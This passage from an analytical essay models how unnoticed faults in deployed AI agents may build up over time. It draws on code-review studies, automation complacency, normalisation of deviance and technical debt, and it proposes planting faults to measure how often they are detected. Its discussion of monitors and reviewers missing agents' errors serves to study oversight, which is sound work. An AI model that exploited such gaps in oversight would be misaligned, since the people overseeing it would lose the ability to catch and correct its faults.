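5. Nobody corrects what nobody notices.

If all five hold, the amount of unseen behaviour should grow. Whether it ever stops growing depends on how quickly teams find and remove that behaviour.

### What "accumulate" means

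It is more useful to count unnoticed departures (faults or rule-breaking habits that are still in effect) than past mistakes, which accumulate trivially because nobody can undo them. The refund agent's outdated copy of the policy counts as one departure, however many wrong refunds it causes, and it drops out of the count when someone replaces the copy.

Suppose n new departures arise each month, and the shop finds and removes a fraction d of the existing stock S. Then

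next month's S = S − dS + n.

The stock stops changing when removals match arrivals (dS = n), so it settles at n/d. As an illustration with invented numbers, ten new departures a month would give:

| Fraction removed each month (d) | Stock after one year | After two years | Level where it settles | Average time before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 4 months |
| 0.05 | 92 | 142 | 200 | 20 months |

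In the second row, the stock rises for years but has an upper limit. It grows without limit only if n keeps rising or d falls towards zero. The fraction d can fall even if the staff work as hard as ever. If the shop has time to fix eight departures a month and ten new ones arise, the stock grows by two every month, and those eight become a smaller and smaller share of it.

### Actions that nobody listed in advance

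Agents choose actions during a run almost by definition, but some have much more freedom than others. Wang and colleagues describe frameworks, including Claude Code, that read a request, build a workflow for it and keep revising that workflow as the task develops. Some also create helper agents during the run. A list of expected actions written before launch could not cover everything these frameworks might do.

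Many teams deliberately avoid such freedom, and most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. This objection is good where it applies, because a team can check nearly everything a narrow agent does. But even a narrow agent makes choices, and the refund agent picked the wrong order despite having only six steps. Step limits also don't help with agents that employees set up on their own. According to Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue*, 54% of respondents in a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 5% of organisations centralised their adoption of agents.

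One premise of the argument is that teams build checks around the actions they expect. Teams often do this, but they don't have to. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary log monitoring flags unusual patterns, so it can miss a run in which the agent plans the task badly but carries out each step normally. A team can instead compare each refund with the returned item. This check works whatever steps the agent took, though it still misses any rules the agent broke along the way.

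Agents can also leave far more text to inspect than human staff do. A clerk who refunds the wrong kettle leaves a payment record and perhaps a note, whereas an agent with full logging leaves a record of every step, including the policy it read. That record helps the shop trace a fault once someone has found it, but it doesn't prompt anyone to look. Still, the objection has force because the argument lacks a figure for how many of a clerk's mistakes go unnoticed. Without one, it can't show that replacing clerks with agents makes the stock of unseen behaviour larger.

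### More work for each reviewer

The most detailed evidence on growing workloads comes from software development, where a colleague normally reviews a proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

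The total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed in kind as well:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
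| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

In the stock model, if departures rose in proportion to pull requests, and the fraction found fell in proportion to the number of reviewers per pull request, the stock would settle at about 6.4 times its old level (3.1 × (3.1 / 1.5)).

The company's quality figures show no such deterioration. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The figures are weaker evidence about hidden faults, because developers reverse or repair only what they have noticed.

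Other sources point to a shortage of reviewers. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found that writers on the subject named review capacity more often than any other problem, in 35 documents from 24 sources. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, an engineering-analytics company, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. But the shortage isn't universal. In the public projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined, the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell steadily, and in the median project it was close to zero.

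All this evidence concerns code, which people can inspect before it takes effect. A refund agent's payments don't wait for inspection in the same way, so reviewers may fall behind faster, or the shop may rely on automatic checks and need fewer reviewers.

### Better models and model reviewers

Departures won't necessarily increase as agents do more work, because better models may make fewer errors. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that in popular code repositories, agents' pull requests contained warning signs of security problems no more often than people's did. It couldn't determine whether this was because the agents wrote cautious code or because people gave them easier tasks.

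For the number of new departures to stay level, the error rate has to fall as fast as the volume rises. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the rate per pull request would have to fall by 68%, and matching human developers wouldn't be enough. The median change at He and colleagues' company also grew from 35 lines to 61. Better models also don't prevent changes around the agent, such as a warehouse renaming a database field or a manager changing the refund policy. So the premise that agents do more and more unattended work holds at the companies with good data, but that alone doesn't show that n is rising.

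Model reviewers pose a more serious challenge to the argument. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over most code inspection, with people reviewing only when the agent's reasoning is uncertain or the stakes are high. At He and colleagues' company, AI review overtook human review within months of the target, and OpenAI already uses a monitor to read nearly all of its internal coding agents' work. If "review capacity" means the ability to read every run, the premise that it grows more slowly is probably false.

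Reading a run is easier than judging it, though. In Rahman and colleagues' test, the best model located the first mistake in under a third of failed runs. Wu adds that a model used as a reviewer is itself part of the system and can fail in the same ways as the parts it checks. The premise should therefore refer to the capacity to judge runs correctly. That version is plausible, but none of these studies measured how fast that capacity grows.

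### Why people may notice less over time

The fraction d also depends on people, and research on older automation gives reasons to expect it to fall. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses factories and aircraft in which a machine does the routine work and a person watches for trouble. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making staff keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control, much as the stock agent hid the renamed field by choosing another.

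*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this by giving 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who often used agents did no better than others, although skilled programmers did better than beginners.

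A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

These results show that people can confidently miss an agent's mistakes. They don't show attention declining over months, and within the session the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. The best support for a gradual decline comes from the researchers' separate interviews with 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires.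 For now, the claim of a long-term effect is an extension of Bainbridge's argument. Anthropic's usage data fit it only partly, since experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often.

Daily work can also drift away from written rules. Scott Snook called this practical drift, which the workplace-safety magazine ISHN quotes as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". Snook developed the idea while analysing the accidental shooting down of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, which killed 26 peacekeepers. At the shop, the rule might be that Ana reads every refund above $100. In December she has time only for those above $500, nothing seems to go wrong, and in January she carries on the same way. The owner still believes she reads every refund above $100. The uncommented approvals at the company in He and colleagues' study look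 similar, but the study didn't compare them with a written rule, so applying practical drift to agents remains an analogy.

In other cases people notice a warning and learn to accept it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers knew that rubber seals in the booster rockets were a problem, but they kept making repairs and the shuttles kept returning, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision process, although she had expected to find managers breaking rules. She called what had happened the normalisation of deviance. In the same way, an engineer might mute an alert after it fires harmlessly on three Mondays, and a real fault could then go unseen.

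In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to companies that build AI models. They name four causes: pressure to deliver, false reassurance from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight. Their case studies are three well-documented disasters, and they say these can't show how often such drift ends in failure. A refund team has different pressures and much smaller stakes. Normalisation of deviance is a reasonable warning for agent operators, but there is no direct evidence that it has made them miss more agent behaviour.

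### Debt, and faults that disappear

Engineers have their own theory of accumulation, based on technical debt, which is the future work created by shortcuts taken to build software quickly. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, engineers at Google, warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that hidden debt "compounds silently". One cause is what they call undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. If the shop's accountants copy figures from the reporting agent's daily email into their forecasts, a fault in the email also affects the forecasts.

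If departures compound, with each existing one creating g new ones a month, the stock settles at n/(d − g), provided d is larger than g. With n = 10 and g = 0.1, the stock levels off at 67 when d is 0.25, but grows without limit when d is 0.05. One fault led to others in Wu's system, where a repair that was supposed to retry failed operations silently stopped twenty other scripts partway through. But a single case can't establish a value for g, and Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt has no strict measure that a team could track over time.

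In *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) apply the idea to agents. They describe teams that keep adding instructions to a prompt, such as "do not promise refunds", until nobody can safely edit it. They distinguish accumulated debt from the recurring cost of supervising an unpredictable agent, which would remain even without debt. Their account is conceptual, and *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) acknowledges that researchers still lack a systematic understanding of such debt.

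Unnoticed faults can disappear by accident, so the premise that they stay uncorrected is too strong. When Anthropic fixed its misrouting of requests, it also fixed agents whose operators had never noticed a problem. If the shop retires an agent and cancels its credentials, that agent's faults stop too.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, measured how long faults last in AI-written code. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written changes in public repositories, then looked for each new issue in the latest version. The number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 in February 2026. Much of this rise must reflect the rapid growth in AI-written code. Overall, 22.7% of the issues they tracked had survived, and the share varied little with age:

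| Time since the issue appeared | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If developers removed a constant fraction every month, far fewer of the oldest issues would remain. The flat pattern suggests that most issues disappear early and the rest tend to stay. That would be worse than the n/d model predicts, because if n stayed at ten new departures a month and two of them were permanent, the stock would keep growing by two a month indefinitely. But the age groups come from different mixes of projects and tools, and in a manual check the method judged survival correctly only about 85% of the time, so this pattern needs confirmation.

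Most of these issues are also minor, which supports the objection that much unseen behaviour is harmless. About 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, that make code harder to maintain. AI-written changes removed slightly more of these than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. A standard checker can find all these issues, so they are more like unread logs than actions that leave no record.

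Teams often ignore low-risk work on purpose. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the projects that merged some changes without review skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a harmless fault can become dangerous later. Liu and colleagues describe a change by GitHub's Copilot that ran a system command in a risky way. It wasn't necessarily exploitable at the time, but an attacker could have used it to run commands if later code had passed outside input to it. The objection limits how much a growing stock matters, and a team should count consequential departures separately.

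### Telling a plateau from endless growth

With these corrections, the argument supports the claim that the stock of unseen behaviour will be larger wherever agents' work grows faster than the ability to judge it. It doesn't show that the stock will grow forever, because n might level off and better checks might raise d.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that agents inevitably become disordered even if nothing around them changes. It describes a system that runs well for weeks until, on the 47th day, one agent fails to pass important context to another. It reports that this pattern occurred regularly in a deployment with more than 100,000 interactions. But a late first failure doesn't show that disorder is increasing. A system with a constant 2% chance of such a failure each day has a 61% chance of at least one within 47 days. Showing an increase would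 require evidence that the failure rate rises over time while the workload stays the same.

Counting discoveries can't settle the question either. Wu kept finding new silent failures at a roughly constant rate, each time in new forms, which fits a small, stable stock as well as a large one. In the illustration with ten new departures a month, the shop eventually finds ten a month whether the stock has settled at 40 or at 200.

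The age of each fault is more informative. Wu recommends recording how long each failure was silent and who noticed it. Once the number of undetected faults has levelled off, the faults the shop finds would be about 4 months old on average if it removes a quarter of them each month, and about 20 months old if it removes a twentieth. A young system can't show this difference. Wu's had been running for about three months, so no fault in it could have gone unnoticed for 20.

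The shop could estimate d sooner by planting 20 harmless faults and counting how many its staff find within a month. If they found five, d would be about 0.25, though with so few faults the true value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.49. Repeating the test each year with more faults would show whether detection was getting worse. The estimate would probably still be too high, because staff can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, which their checks are most likely to cover.
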